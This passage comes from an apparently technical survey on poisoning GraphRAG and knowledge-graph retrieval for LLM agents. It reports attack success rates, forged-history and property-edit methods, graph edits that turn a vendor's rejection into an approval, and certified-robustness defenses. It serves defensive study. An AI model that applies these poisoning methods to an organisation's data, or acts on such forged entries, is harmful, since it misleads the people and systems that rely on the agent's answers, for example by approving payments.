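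An attack counted as successful only if GPT-4o judged that the answer supported the attacker's target. PoisonedRAG planted five texts per question, and the other attacks planted one. CorruptRAG, described earlier, presents the correct answer as outdated and was designed for plain RAG. The table shows success rates for questions about medical guidelines and questions from MuSiQue.

| Attack | Medical, plain RAG | Medical, local search | Medical, global search | MuSiQue, plain RAG | MuSiQue, local search | MuSiQue, global search |
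|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 72.2% | 15.2% | 10.4% | 84.2% | 53.6% | 6.3% |
| CorruptRAG | 72.0% | 34.2% | 19.6% | 83.4% | 79.7% | 10.8% |
| GRAGPoison | 69.9% | 28.7% | 12.6% | 87.9% | 80.2% | 6.7% |
| KEPo | 71.2% | 63.2% | 43.3% | 85.2% | 83.2% | 10.3% |

KEPo had a large lead on the medical questions, but on MuSiQue it had only a small lead with local search and none with global search. Some of its successes were on questions the system had got wrong before the attack. Leaving those out reduces its average success rate with local search from 72.2% to 63.1%. This average also includes a third set of questions, about stories.

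The forged history contributes to these results. On the story questions, KEPo succeeded 63.3% of the time against LightRAG with local search, but only 36.6% of the time without the passages that led up to the true fact and from there to the false one. A version that also linked the planted texts for different questions to one another did only slightly better than the basic attack.

Chen and colleagues tested three defenses against KEPo: rewording the question, instructing the model to ignore instructions in retrieved text, and removing text that looked like a command. None lowered the attack's success rate by more than 0.6 points. The last two had little chance of working because KEPo's text contains no commands.

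### Changing a few words of genuine text

Wen and colleagues consider an attacker who can't add documents but can make small edits to existing ones, such as Wikipedia pages. They present a targeted attack and one that damages the whole graph.

The targeted attack picks an entity from the question and looks for a community where a small edit would have a large effect. It scores each community as

V = (1 + D)(1 + C) / log(1 + L)

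D is the entity's degree within the community, C measures how often the entity lies on the shortest paths between others, and L is the length of the community's summary. A high score means the entity is central and the summary is short. The attacker then ranks the chunks about that entity and its neighbors and has a language model rewrite the most influential ones.

This attack succeeded on 93.1% of questions about *The Little Prince* and 91.3% on average over three texts, compared with 70.4% for PoisonedRAG. It changed an average of 155 to 334 words per text, or 0.16% to 0.81% of the words. Rewriting three chunks was enough for nearly the full effect.

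The second attack targets the words that show two passages are about the same thing. A report might name Quillon Freight in its opening paragraph and later state that "it" failed the review. If the attacker changes "it" to "the contractor", the system may attach the failure to a separate entity. A search for Quillon would then miss the failed review, although the report contains no false statement.

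Changing 60 words in a 134,072-word text (0.045%) left GraphRAG's graph with about as many nodes and edges as before, but only 56% of the original nodes and 28% of the original edges remained. Accuracy on questions fell from 95% to 50% with GraphRAG and from 90% to 45% with LightRAG. Replacing words with synonyms lowered GraphRAG's accuracy only to 85%.

These are striking results from small experiments. Wen and colleagues used 20 to 30 questions per text, so a 45-point drop is about 9 to 14 questions. The edges a language model extracts also vary from run to run, so some of the missing ones might have disappeared without any attack.

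Wen and colleagues assume that the attacker can't see the graph, but computing the targeted attack's score V requires the graph's communities and their summaries. An attacker with the same source text could build a copy of the graph, though it might differ from the real one. Chen and colleagues left the targeted attack out of their comparison because it requires access to the database.

### How much protection the graph gives

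Liang et al. and Chen et al. both found that PoisonedRAG does worse against a graph than against plain RAG, so the protection appears to be real. It is much weaker against an attacker who adapts the text. When GraphRAG's local search replaced plain RAG on MuSiQue, PoisonedRAG lost about 31 points in both studies, but KEPo lost only two.

The attacker may not need a method designed for graphs. CorruptRAG lost fewer than four points on MuSiQue and did better than GRAGPoison on the medical questions. CorruptRAG, GRAGPoison and KEPo all use a story in which a new fact replaces an old one. The results reported by He are consistent with this, since a text attack succeeded on 33 of 150 questions and a graph attack without such a story succeeded on only 22.

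Global search seems harder to poison, probably because a few planted sentences barely change the summary of a large community. But a question about one vendor's approval would normally go to local search. Chen and colleagues also used a simplified version of GraphRAG that chooses communities differently in global search, so the low rates may not apply to Microsoft's own system.

A knowledge graph can make an isolated false statement less likely to reach the model, but none of the steps checks whether the statement is true. An attacker can weaken this protection by writing a document in which the false statement fits in better with its surroundings.

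### Editing text compared with editing edges

Graph-learning researchers study structural perturbations, in which the attacker usually knows the graph and chooses exactly which edges to change. But an attacker who plants text has to guess what the graph contains and can't be sure which edges the text will produce.

An attacker who doesn't know the graph is at only a small disadvantage, because they can work out most of what they need from the questions. GRAGPoison succeeded on 81% to 98% of questions when the attacker knew the graph and on 76% to 96% when the attacker had to infer it, a difference of 2 to 8 points.

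Attack budgets are harder to compare. Graph-learning papers count changed edges, while an attacker who works through text has a limited number of documents or words. A planted sentence may produce several edges or none. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the graph lost about 270 of its 379 original edges after 60 words were changed. A company therefore can't work out how many altered words its system can withstand from a guarantee that holds for up to ten changed edges, such as researchers have developed for community detection.

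Text attacks also have to get through extraction, but an attacker with access to the system's files can skip that step. *Hop-Decayed Influence* (2026) describes an attack on the information that GraphRAG systems store alongside the graph, such as summaries in plain files and scores in unprotected caches. These systems often have no separate check that this information is intact. Altering it can change which parts of the graph the system searches without changing any nodes or edges.

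## Editing a knowledge graph directly

An attacker who can write to a graph database can add, delete or change facts directly, without having to get a sentence through extraction or to the top of a search ranking. An agent that looks up an altered fact with a structured query gets the edited version as its answer.

For the payments agent, the question about Quillon Freight becomes a request for every outcome at the end of a two-edge path. If G is the set of triples in the graph, the database returns

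{ o : (Quillon Freight, assessed in, r) ∈ G and (r, outcome, o) ∈ G for some review r }

Under this rule the database doesn't score triples, so it returns every one that fits the pattern, planted or not. An attacker who can only add facts therefore can't push true ones out of the results, which is possible with planted passages.

An attacker's main obstacle is getting write access, which companies may grant more widely than they realize. The company system studied in *Oracle Poisoning* connected agents to its graph through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking agents to tools. All sessions shared one database login with write access, so anyone who could use the tool could edit the graph. An outsider would have to trick an employee into running a query or compromise the software that loads data into the graph. Some public graphs are more open. In *RAG Safety*, Zhao,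 Chen and colleagues (2025) point out that users can edit Wikidata, although deleting or changing facts in such graphs often requires extra permission.

### One edge added, one deleted, one property changed

Graph databases also store properties, which are values attached to a node or an edge, such as a date. Suppose the node at the end of Quillon's path belongs only to Review 118 and has a "decision" property set to "rejected". Suppose also that another vendor passed Review 131, which therefore already leads to an approval. Each edit in the table starts from the correct graph.

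| Edit | What the query returns | Likely effect on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | Rejected | It refuses the payment |
| Add the edge (Quillon Freight, assessed in, Review 131) | Rejected and approved | It has to choose, and may take Review 131 for the more recent one |
| Delete the edge (Review 118, outcome, rejected) | Nothing | It can't confirm Quillon's status |
| Change the decision from "rejected" to "approved" | Approved | It approves the payment |

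The added edge completes a second path because the rest of that path already exists. The deletion breaks the only path, which helps Quillon only if the company pays vendors with no rejection on record. It would help more if Quillon had passed an older review, because deleting the link to Review 118 would leave the old approval as the only answer. The property change leaves every node and edge in place, so comparing the graph's structure before and after would not reveal it.

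### False nodes in a production graph

The graph in *Oracle Poisoning* has about 42 million nodes and describes a company's software, including which functions call which others and which packages each project depends on. The researchers, several of them from Microsoft, had permission to attack it. They added 19 nodes across five scenarios and then removed them all.

In one scenario, an agent had to judge whether a function was safe from SQL injection, an attack in which hostile input runs as a database command. Before the attack, the agent found no record of the function and said it couldn't confirm that the code cleaned its input. The researchers then added three nodes to the graph that formed a chain of calls. The middle node was an input-cleaning function that didn't exist in the real code. The agent followed the chain and concluded that the risk appeared to be under control. In another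 scenario, the agent recommended a fake version of a package, numbered 99.0.1, because that was the highest version number in the graph.

In the main experiment, the researchers gave nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google a tool for querying the graph and asked whether SQL injection was mitigated in the function. They ran 30 trials with each model. One trial timed out, and the models accepted the false chain in the other 269. They also accepted the fake package in all 270 of its trials.

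The tool in the main experiment returned the same three false nodes for every query, but the results were the same when the researchers repeated the test on a live, poisoned database. Six of the 30 answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 were mixed. The researchers counted these as acceptances because the model accepted the false claim in each and only added caveats. Without them, its acceptance rate is 80%.

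A more important limitation is that the agents had no other source to consult, so the tests show how agents treat a plausible result that nothing contradicts. The researchers didn't test people, who might well accept the same result.

The wording of the question also strongly affected how often the models accepted the false chain. When the researchers asked three of the models to analyze the function's security in general, rather than answer yes or no, acceptance fell to 3.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 6.9% for GPT-5-mini and 55.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models tended to hedge, which doesn't mean they noticed the forgery. A payments agent usually needs a yes or no, so its task is closer to the test in which every model accepted the false chain.

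### Attacker skill and how the data arrives

The researchers varied how skillfully the attacker made the false nodes and ran 20 to 30 trials for each combination of model and skill level. The table shows how often the models accepted the result when it came through the tool.

| Quality of the false nodes | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious names, such as one containing "hack" | 0% | 0% | 0% |
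| Reasonable names but a visible mistake, such as the wrong file type | 31.6% | 30.0% | 15.0% |
| Correct naming style and a reference to a security standard | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The same, with fake reviews and security tests | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The paper describes these as strict counts, but the first 100% for Claude must include the six mixed answers. An attacker can reach the third level by copying the style of existing nodes, which anyone with write access can probably read.

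Some models rejected the same data more often when it came as text in the prompt than when it came from a tool. GPT-5.1 never accepted the false chain as text but always accepted it from the tool. GPT-4o accepted it every time in both forms, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly every time. A company that tests a model by pasting poisoned data into a chat could therefore wrongly conclude that its agent is safe.

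Whether models trust tools more than text seems to depend on the model and the exact format. A further experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.6 varied the message type, data format and instructions, with ten trials for each of 16 combinations. The model accepted the claim every time the data was in the user's message. It accepted the claim less often in only three combinations, all of which had plain text instead of structured data in a tool message. In one of these, acceptance fell to 40%.

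The models did resist one kind of content, visibly dangerous code, such as code that skipped security certificate checks. When the graph presented such code as the company's standard practice, they accepted it in only 0% to 20% of trials. They recognized the code as bad from what they already knew, without checking where the entry came from, so the payments agent, which has no prior knowledge of Quillon, could not detect a false entry about it in the same way.

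*Oracle Poisoning* dates from May 2026, and the newest models it tested, such as GPT-5.2, are no longer current. Newer models probably have the same weakness. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, published in September 2026, tested 14 models with false results from web searches, code execution and other language models. None consistently resisted false results from all three, although the study didn't include graph queries.

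The experiments also cover only one deployment. The researchers judged from public documentation that Sourcegraph's coding assistant Cody met all five of their conditions for the attack, which include open write access and no record of where entries came from. They judged that three other code-analysis products partly met the conditions. The researchers didn't attack any of the four products.

### False triples alongside true ones

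Zhao and colleagues attacked four systems that answer questions from Freebase, a large public knowledge graph. Their attacker could read the graph but didn't know the correct answers. The attacker could only add triples, at most 20 per question, and had to use entities and relations already in the graph. Each question came with a portion of Freebase averaging about 4,200 triples.

For each question, the attacker used GPT-4 to generate five plausible wrong answers. The attacker then used a model trained on the graph to generate chains of relations that might lead to an answer, and attached the wrong answers to the ends of those chains. For a question about the language of the country that had appointed Michelle Bachelet to a government post, the genuine path runs from Bachelet to Chile to Spanish, and the attacker added an edge from Chile to Italian.

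In the two systems that the researchers examined in detail, retrieval returned at least one false triple for over 90% of the questions. How often the model then used the false triple varied much more. On CWQ, the harder set of questions, SubgraphRAG gave a false answer to only about half of the questions for which it had retrieved a false triple. The table shows how often each system's first answer was correct and how often it was one of the attacker's five answers. WebQSP has mostly simple questions, and CWQ has more that need several steps.

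| System and questions | Correct before the attack | Correct after the attack | Attacker's answer after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoG, WebQSP | 79.6% | 48.5% | 42.8% |
| SubgraphRAG, WebQSP | 76.7% | 66.2% | 18.9% |
| GCR, WebQSP | 78.5% | 69.1% | 14.4% |
| G-retriever, WebQSP | 64.5% | 59.6% | 15.0% |
| RoG, CWQ | 56.9% | 40.0% | 43.2% |
| SubgraphRAG, CWQ | 53.9% | 46.3% | 29.0% |
| GCR, CWQ | 53.0% | 47.4% | 19.1% |

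The last column overstates the damage. On CWQ, RoG gave one of the attacker's answers 43.2% of the time, but its share of correct answers fell by only 17 percentage points, so many of the attacker's answers probably replaced ones that were already wrong. The attack also counted as a success if RoG gave any of five wrong answers to a question, while someone at Quillon needs one specific wrong answer.

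GCR may have held up better than RoG because a model trained on the graph proposes answers and a separate, general-purpose model chooses among them. In RoG, the graph-trained model does both. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models that are better at reasoning over graphs are also easier to mislead, but their evidence is thin. Of the six models they tried in RoG, the best lost 46% of its F1, a score for how closely the answers match the correct ones, and the weakest, Llama 2 7B, lost 44%.

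These rates are far below the 100% in *Oracle Poisoning*, even though the models were older. This is probably because the true triples were still in the graph and the questions were about public facts that may have been in the models' training data.

*Making Theft Useless* describes a way to protect a knowledge graph against theft by adding plausible false facts, such as a triple naming Martin Scorsese as the director of *Titanic*. An encrypted label on every node and edge shows whether it is false, and the owner's system uses a secret key to remove the false ones from each result. A thief without the key gets true and false facts together.

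The method, called AURA, finds a small set of nodes that touches every edge in the graph. For each of these nodes, it generates candidate false edges and fake nodes that copy the real node's connections, then keeps the candidate that changes the system's answers most. In tests with four models and four sets of questions, the thief's system retrieved false facts for every question and failed on 94% to 96% of the questions it had previously answered correctly.

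On MetaQA, a set of questions about films, 56.6% of the failed answers mixed true and false facts, 24.7% were entirely wrong and 18.7% were refusals. When asked for a film's genre, one system correctly listed thriller and drama but added comedy, which counted as a failure. Such failures are enough to ruin a stolen graph, but an attacker who needs a clear yes for Quillon would succeed much less often.

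The owner could also add false facts on a scale that few attackers could match. The researchers added 252,145 false triples to a film graph with only 134,741 genuine ones. AURA therefore provides little evidence of how much damage a few false facts can do.

When the owner of a knowledge graph plants false facts to make stolen copies less useful, a thief has difficulty finding them. A detector that looked for unusual structure found 4.1% of them, and one that looked for implausible combinations found 3.3%. The researchers also trained a TransE model on the clean graph, which a thief wouldn't have, and used it to delete implausible triples. This removed 19.8% of the false triples, but the system still failed on 82.3% of the questions it had once answered correctly. The owner can remove every false triple because labels record which ones are false. A company whose graph was poisoned by an attacker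 has the same difficulty as the thief unless it keeps a record of who wrote each entry.

### Changing a property

An existing node keeps its genuine origin when an attacker changes it. *Oracle Poisoning* altered a function's properties so that the function appeared to handle database queries safely and to have passed a security review. All three models tested accepted the new values in every valid trial.

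The researchers then showed the models both the old and new versions of the properties, and acceptance was still between 96.6% and 100%. The models treated the change as an ordinary software fix. For these tests, the researchers pasted the properties into the prompt instead of delivering them through a tool. In Quillon's case, a history showing "rejected" in March and "approved" in May would look like the history of a vendor that had fixed its problems.

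Version history worked better against added nodes. When the models could see that the input-cleaning function was missing from an earlier version of the graph, they flagged it as a suspicious recent addition. But a genuine new vendor review would also be missing from last month's version. In a graph that changes daily, this check could raise many false alarms unless the history also shows who made each change.

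### Deleting the facts that connect others

The damage from deleting facts depends on which ones the attacker removes. *GraphRAG-LTM* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a GraphRAG system that first finds relevant passages and then uses triples to reach connected ones. The attacker is an insider who can edit the small graph the system builds for each question. The insider deletes 5% of that graph's triples, starting with bridges, which link the main entities of different documents.

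On 7,405 multi-hop questions, deleting bridge triples reduced the F1 of the answers from 55.8 to 52.8. Deleting the same number of triples at random reduced it only to 55.3. The loss from deleting bridges is still small, probably because the system can also read the original passages.

Deletion did more harm to retrieval when the attacker could also replace words in the question with synonyms. Replacing words alone lowered the F1 for finding supporting facts from 38.3 to 37.9, deleting bridges alone lowered it to 37.0, and doing both lowered it to 31.3. Tang and colleagues suggest that the graph normally helps the system recover from a poor first search, and that deleting bridges prevents this. An attacker with full access to the retriever did far more damage to the answers by using its gradients to choose the replacement words, which didn't have to be synonyms. That reduced the answers'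 F1 to 28.6, and deleting bridges as well lowered it only to 27.4.

In *MissDiag*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied gaps in graphs without assuming an attacker. They removed the same share of edges from different parts of the graph and found that answer quality fell most when the missing edges were next to the answer. Removing edges around the entity named in the question often made no difference, and sometimes helped. For Quillon, the edge next to the answer is the one from Review 118 to its outcome. An agent that relies on a structured query has no passages to fall back on, so losing that edge would leave it without an answer.

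### Which defenses worked

The simplest defense in *Oracle Poisoning* is to make the agents' database connection read-only. This prevents anyone from editing the graph through the agents' tools, whichever model the company uses, and it causes no false alarms. It doesn't stop an attacker who has a separate database login or who corrupts the software that loads the data.

Telling the models to verify every tool result independently had no measurable effect. They acknowledged the instruction in their reasoning and accepted the false data anyway. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) found that skeptical prompts helped slightly on questions answered with unreliable search results, raising F1 by 1.4 to 5.7 points. That study also tested a check that sampled two results for each query and rejected them if they differed too much. This can catch random errors, but a poisoned graph would return the same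 false fact both times.

*Oracle Poisoning* also tests whether models change their answers when asked to reconsider. When asked whether an attacker might have planted that particular function, the three models changed their answers in 96.7% to 100% of trials with the tool. But a defender would have to know which entry to ask about. The paper gives no false-alarm rate for this test, so the models may have been responding only to the suggestion. When asked a general question about the quality of the evidence, the models raised doubts about genuine data exactly as often as about poisoned data.

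Giving the agents a second source worked much better. The researchers added a tool for searching the source code, which showed that the input-cleaning function didn't exist. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then never accepted the graph's version without question, while GPT-5-mini accepted it that way in two of eight valid trials. Most often, the models pointed out the contradiction and recommended investigating. The tests were small, with ten trials per model, and the second source clearly contradicted the graph.

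Checking another source may not help if that source doesn't mention the false claim. In an earlier test, the agent could also search the company's task records, which didn't mention the supposed security fix. The agent kept its conclusion, explaining that not every code change appears in those records.

An attacker could also poison the second source. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) tests this possibility on agents that analyze data. The researchers falsify a tool's output while leaving the underlying data correct, and in some tests they also falsify the results of the agent's follow-up checks. They argue that an evaluation should record both whether the agent made a check and what evidence the check returned.

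In the code-graph example, an attacker would need write access to both the source code and the graph to poison both sources, and companies usually review code changes before accepting them. For Quillon, the second source might be the signed review report. The report would protect the company only if the person who edited the graph couldn't also edit the report, and it would be useless if the company generated it from the graph.

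## How robustness to graph changes is certified

The defenses described so far are supported only by tests, which cover just the attacks someone thought to try. A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated budget can change an output. Graph-learning researchers have produced certificates for GNNs that classify nodes, and the simplest can be computed with little more than arithmetic.

### What a certificate claims

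Let G be a graph, g a model and B(G) the set of all graphs that an attacker could make from G within the budget. A certificate for G states that

g(G′) = g(G) for every G′ in B(G)

Testing cannot establish this because there are too many possible changes to try. A paper in the citation graph Cora has 2,707 possible links to other papers, and there are more than 10³⁹ ways to change 15 of them. A failed attack shows only that the particular changes it made were harmless. The defenses that Mujkanovic and colleagues broke had done well in such tests. Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, argue that developers should never assume that a defense with no proof of robustness will hold against future attackers.

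A certificate guarantees only that an answer stays the same, so a wrong answer can be certified too. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test questions that the model answers both correctly and with a certificate at a given budget.

Certificates can also help a company whose graph an attacker has already altered. Suppose the attacker made at most six changes, and the model's answer on the altered graph is certified against any set of up to six changes. The certificate then covers the clean graph, so the model would have given the same answer on it.

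### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing runs a model on many randomly altered copies of the input and takes the majority answer. The company from earlier uses a GNN to label linked vendors high-risk or low-risk. The GNN labels Quillon Freight high-risk, and an attacker wants to change that label by adding links to low-risk vendors. The company makes many copies of the graph, dropping each edge with probability 0.9 in each copy, and runs the GNN on every copy.

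1. On the clean graph, 95% of the copies give "high-risk".
2. The attacker adds r links. In a copy of the attacked graph, all r of them disappear with probability 0.9ʳ.
3. Copies without the added links look exactly like copies of the clean graph, so 95% of them still give "high-risk".
4. In the worst case, every copy that keeps an added link gives "low-risk".

The share of copies that give "high-risk" after the attack is therefore at least

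0.95 × 0.9ʳ

This is 85.5% for one added link, 50.5% for six and 45.4% for seven, so the majority provably survives six added links, whichever vendors the attacker chooses. The argument doesn't depend on how the GNN works, so it applies to any model.

The noise level also limits how many added links the proof can cover. Even if every copy of the clean graph were classified as "high-risk", the limit would be six, because seven added links would all disappear in only 47.8% of copies. Certifying 20 added links this way would require dropping at least 96.6% of the edges.

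The same noise protects better against deletion. If the attacker deletes r links, all r are already missing from a fraction 0.9ʳ of the clean copies. At worst, all the wrong answers (5% of copies) come from that fraction, and the error rate after the attack is 0.05 / 0.9ʳ. This rate stays below one half for up to 21 deleted links.

The company can't run every possible copy, so it samples perhaps 10,000 and uses a cautious lower estimate of the winning share. The certificate therefore holds with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%.

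Dropping 90% of the edges lowers accuracy. *AuditVotes* (Lai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the nearest figures, for a GCN on the citation graph Cora-ML. With 80% of the edges dropped, the smoothed model classified 78.1% of papers correctly before any attack. With a related method that shows the model about 5% of the edges at a time, it classified 68.3% correctly. Accuracy with 90% dropped is probably between these two figures.

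Smoothing would do much more harm on the payment question. The answer depends on two edges, from Quillon to Review 118 and from the review to its outcome, and only one copy in 100 keeps both. Smoothing works when a model can still find the answer after losing most of the evidence. That is realistic for a paper's subject, but not for a fact that the graph records once.

### The general bound

Wang, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Structural Perturbation*, derive a bound for an attacker who may both add and delete edges. They write the graph's links as a list s of zeros and ones, with one entry for each pair of nodes that the attacker could link or unlink. The noise ε leaves each entry alone with probability β and flips it with probability 1 − β. If f is the original model and ⊕ means flipping the marked entries, the smoothed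 model is

g(s) = argmax over c of Pr(f(s ⊕ ε) = c)

An attack δ flips up to k entries. Let X = s ⊕ ε be a noisy copy of the clean graph and Y = s ⊕ δ ⊕ ε a noisy copy of the attacked one. Any particular graph z can arise as either, and f gives the same answer for z in both cases. The attack changes only how often z comes up. If z differs from the clean graph in w entries and from the attacked graph in v, then

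Pr(X = z) / Pr(Y = z) = (β / (1 − β))^(v − w)

With β above one half, graphs closer to the clean one have high ratios, which means that the attack makes them rarer. The worst possible model would give its correct answers on exactly those graphs. Let p_A be a lower limit on the winning label's share of the clean copies, and p_B an upper limit on the runner-up's. The proof fills a region 𝒜 with graphs, starting from the highest ratio, until Pr(X ∈ 𝒜) = p_A. It fills a region ℬ starting from the lowest ratio, until Pr(X ∈ ℬ) = p_B. A standard result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, then gives

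Pr(f(Y) = winner) ≥ Pr(Y ∈ 𝒜)

Pr(f(Y) = runner-up) ≤ Pr(Y ∈ ℬ)

The certified size K is the largest k for which Pr(Y ∈ 𝒜) > Pr(Y ∈ ℬ).

Suppose an attacker changes one entry, with β = 0.7, p_A = 0.95 and p_B = 0.05. Noisy copies of the clean graph keep its value for that entry 70% of the time. Region 𝒜 contains all of these copies and a further 25 percentage points from the rest. After the attack, the first part falls from 70% to 30%, and the second grows by a factor of 7/3, from 25% to 58%. The winning answer keeps at least 88% of the votes, so it does not change.

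Wang and colleagues also prove that this noise cannot give a larger guarantee without assumptions about the model. On Cora, a smoothed GCN had a certified accuracy of 0.55 against five changed edges, 0.50 against ten and 0.49 against 15. The last figure means that the model gave the right subject for 49 of the 100 test papers and that no set of 15 changes could alter those answers. The attacker could change only the edges of the paper under attack.

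At β = 0.7, the noise in this experiment flips 30% of a paper's 2,707 possible edges, which adds about 800 false edges to a paper that has about four real ones. At β = 0.5, the edges become pure noise. The certificate then covers any number of changed edges but is worthless, because the model ignores the graph and classifies papers by their words alone. Certified accuracy is therefore not very informative unless it is reported with the accuracy of a model that ignores the edges.

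### Noise for sparse graphs

Most pairs of nodes in a real graph have no edge between them, so noise that treats all pairs alike mostly adds edges. Bojchevski and colleagues calculate that flipping 1% of pairs in the citation graph Cora-ML would add about 79,000 random edges, or 28 per paper, when the average paper has six. Their sparsity-aware smoothing uses two probabilities, p₋ for deleting an existing edge and p₊ for adding a missing one. A company can then use noise that deletes most edges but adds very few. It also gets separate budgets for an attacker's additions and deletions.

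They also greatly reduced the computation needed for the certificate. For an attack that adds r_a edges and deletes r_d, the proof needs only r_a + r_d + 1 regions of equal ratio, however large the graph is.

Sparsity-aware noise still has trouble with many added edges, because deleting edges alone can certify robustness to only a few. To certify robustness to 20 added edges, AuditVotes uses noise that also connects a fifth of all unconnected node pairs. On Cora-ML, this adds almost 800,000 false edges to a graph with about 8,000 real ones. With this noise, the plain smoothed model classified only 14.0% of papers correctly, about the same as guessing among seven subjects.

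AuditVotes repairs each noisy copy before the GCN processes it. A small model predicts from the words in two papers whether they are probably linked, then removes improbable edges and restores probable ones. On Cora-ML, this raised accuracy without an attack to 75.0% and certified accuracy against 20 added edges to 71.2%. The paper's headline improvement of more than 400% is large because the starting point was so low. With noise that only deleted edges, repair raised certified accuracy against 20 deletions from 48.8% to 61.4%.

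The repair step becomes part of the model that the company smooths, so the original proof still applies. On PubMed, another citation graph, certified accuracy was 80.0% at every budget from zero to 20 added edges. An attacker's edges matter little if the system rebuilds the graph from the text. But the repair step relies on the papers' words, which Lai and colleagues assume the attacker can't change. If Quillon writes the description in its own vendor record, it could manipulate that description instead of the edges.

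AuditVotes has an optional filter that discards votes in which the model has low confidence. Lai and colleagues state that the certificate still holds with any filter that sees only the noisy copy, but this seems to need a further condition. Suppose the noise drops 90% of edges, and the filter keeps the votes from only five of every 100 noisy copies of the clean graph, all of them correct. The attacker adds one edge, which remains in ten of every 100 copies. The filter might keep the votes from all ten, each of them wrong, against an average of 4.5 correct votes from the other 90. One added edge could therefore overturn a vote that was unanimous on the clean graph. Counting discarded votes as votes for the runner-up would avoid this. The accuracy figures above are for repair without the filter.

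### Voting over separate groups of edges

Another kind of certificate uses no random noise. It splits the edges into groups that share no edges, runs the model on each group alone, and counts the answers as votes. This is one form of isolate and vote. GNNCert, a method for classifying whole graphs, assigns edges with a hash function, a fixed calculation that turns the names of an edge's two nodes into a number:

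group of edge (u, v) = hash(u, v) mod T + 1

T is the number of groups. An edge's group depends only on the edge itself, so adding or deleting an edge changes only one group.

Suppose the leading answer has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂. One edit can change at most one vote, and the worst change moves a vote from the leader to the runner-up. After m edits, the leader has at least n₁ − m votes and the runner-up at most n₂ + m. The answer survives if

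n₁ − m > n₂ + m

so it survives up to

⌊(n₁ − n₂ − 1) / 2⌋ edits

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With 20 votes against 8, this is ⌊11 / 2⌋ = 5. Five edits could leave the vote at 15 to 13, and a sixth could tie it at 14 each.

This certificate holds with certainty and needs one model run per group, instead of thousands. The company still has to trade accuracy for robustness, because with T groups the certificate covers at most ⌊(T − 1) / 2⌋ edits, and each extra group gives the model fewer edges in each run.

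*AGNNCert* (Li and Wang, 2025) extended the method to classifying single nodes and to attackers who change edges, nodes and features together. It reports certified accuracy of about 70% for nodes against up to 200 changes, and about 60% for whole graphs against up to ten.

The method also scales. *AuditVotes* includes a test of AGNNCert on an Amazon graph of 2.4 million products, using 100 groups. Accuracy was 84.2% without an attack and 83.0% with a certificate against 30 changes, and the test run took about two and a half minutes. Each group held only about one link for every four products, so the predictions must have relied mostly on the products' own features.

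### When the attacker adds nodes

A certificate for six added edges can fail against two fake accounts. If each account adds five edges, noise that drops 90% of edges removes all ten in only 35% of the noisy copies of the graph. No certificate is possible because that share is below one half.

Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Node-aware Bi-smoothing*, add a second kind of noise that deletes whole nodes together with their edges. If the noise deletes each edge with probability p_e and each node with probability p_n, and the attacker injects ρ nodes with at most τ edges each, the chance that all the injected edges disappear is

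p̃ = (p_n + (1 − p_n)(p_e + p_n − p_e p_n)^τ)^ρ

An injected edge disappears if the noise deletes the injected node, the edge itself or the node at its other end. The answer survives if

p̃ (p_A − p_B + 1) > 1

Since p_A − p_B can't exceed 1, p̃ must be above one half. With both deletion probabilities at 0.9 and five edges per injected node, p̃ is still 95% for ten injected nodes.

On Cora-ML, this method had a certified accuracy of 72.9% against ten injected nodes with five edges each, while sparsity-aware smoothing had 0%. Without an attack, its accuracy was 73.5%, compared with 80.9% for sparsity-aware smoothing and 81.6% for an undefended GCN. The small gap between 73.5% and 72.9% suggests that the model relied little on the graph. If the noise deletes nodes and edges with probability 0.9 each, a genuine edge survives in one noisy copy in 1,000 on average. However, Lai and colleagues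 discarded settings in which the smoothed model was no better than a network that ignores edges.

A model can resist an attack even when its robustness can't be certified. In one setting, a model kept 81.4% accuracy under an actual attack with ten injected nodes, although its certified accuracy was zero. The proof assumes the worst case for every copy of the graph in which an injected edge survives, and real attacks do less damage.

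Their guarantee also depends on the limit τ. In a vote over groups of edges, a fake vendor linked to hundreds of others could have a link in every group and change every vote. Li and Wang prevent this by treating each link as two one-way edges and putting all the edges that leave a node into the same group. In the other groups, an injected node can receive information but can't pass any on, so it changes at most one vote however many links it has. On the Amazon graph, certified accuracy with this split was 83.5% at every budget up to 30.

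### Changes made before training

A company that retrains its graph model on the current store also has to consider changes made before training. Smoothing can cover these changes if it treats training and prediction as one function, but the company must then train a new model on every noisy copy of the graph. Lai and colleagues trained 1,000 models this way and certified 55.4% of papers in Cora-ML against ten nodes injected before training.

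The results for a film recommender were much weaker. Before any attack, 20.9% of the recommended films matched films the user had rated. With ten fake users who each rated up to ten films, the share that could be guaranteed was 1.8%.

*Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) uses a vote among classifiers instead of noise. It uses a hash function to split each training graph into subgraphs with no shared edges and trains a separate classifier on each resulting set, so a changed training edge can affect only one classifier. It then splits the test graph in the same way and combines the classifiers' predictions by vote.

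### Certifying communities

The communities that GraphRAG finds determine what its summaries cover. In *Certified Robustness of Community Detection against Adversarial Structural Perturbation via Randomized Smoothing*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020) certify whether a chosen set of nodes stays in one community. Their function returns 1 if a community-finding method puts all the chosen nodes together and 0 if it doesn't. Smoothing this function gives a budget of graph changes within which an attacker provably can't split the set, or can't merge nodes that belong apart.

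The tests used graphs of emails, co-authors and Amazon products. The set of chosen nodes had two members by default. With larger sets, it was harder to certify that the nodes would stay in the same community and easier to certify that they would not all end up in one. The attacker controlled 100 random nodes and could change only the edges between them.

For the payments agent, such a certificate could guarantee that Quillon and Review 118 stay in the same community, but not that the community's summary is true. An attacker could leave every edge in place and change the review's outcome from "rejected" to "approved". The language model would then summarize the right entities but report the wrong outcome.

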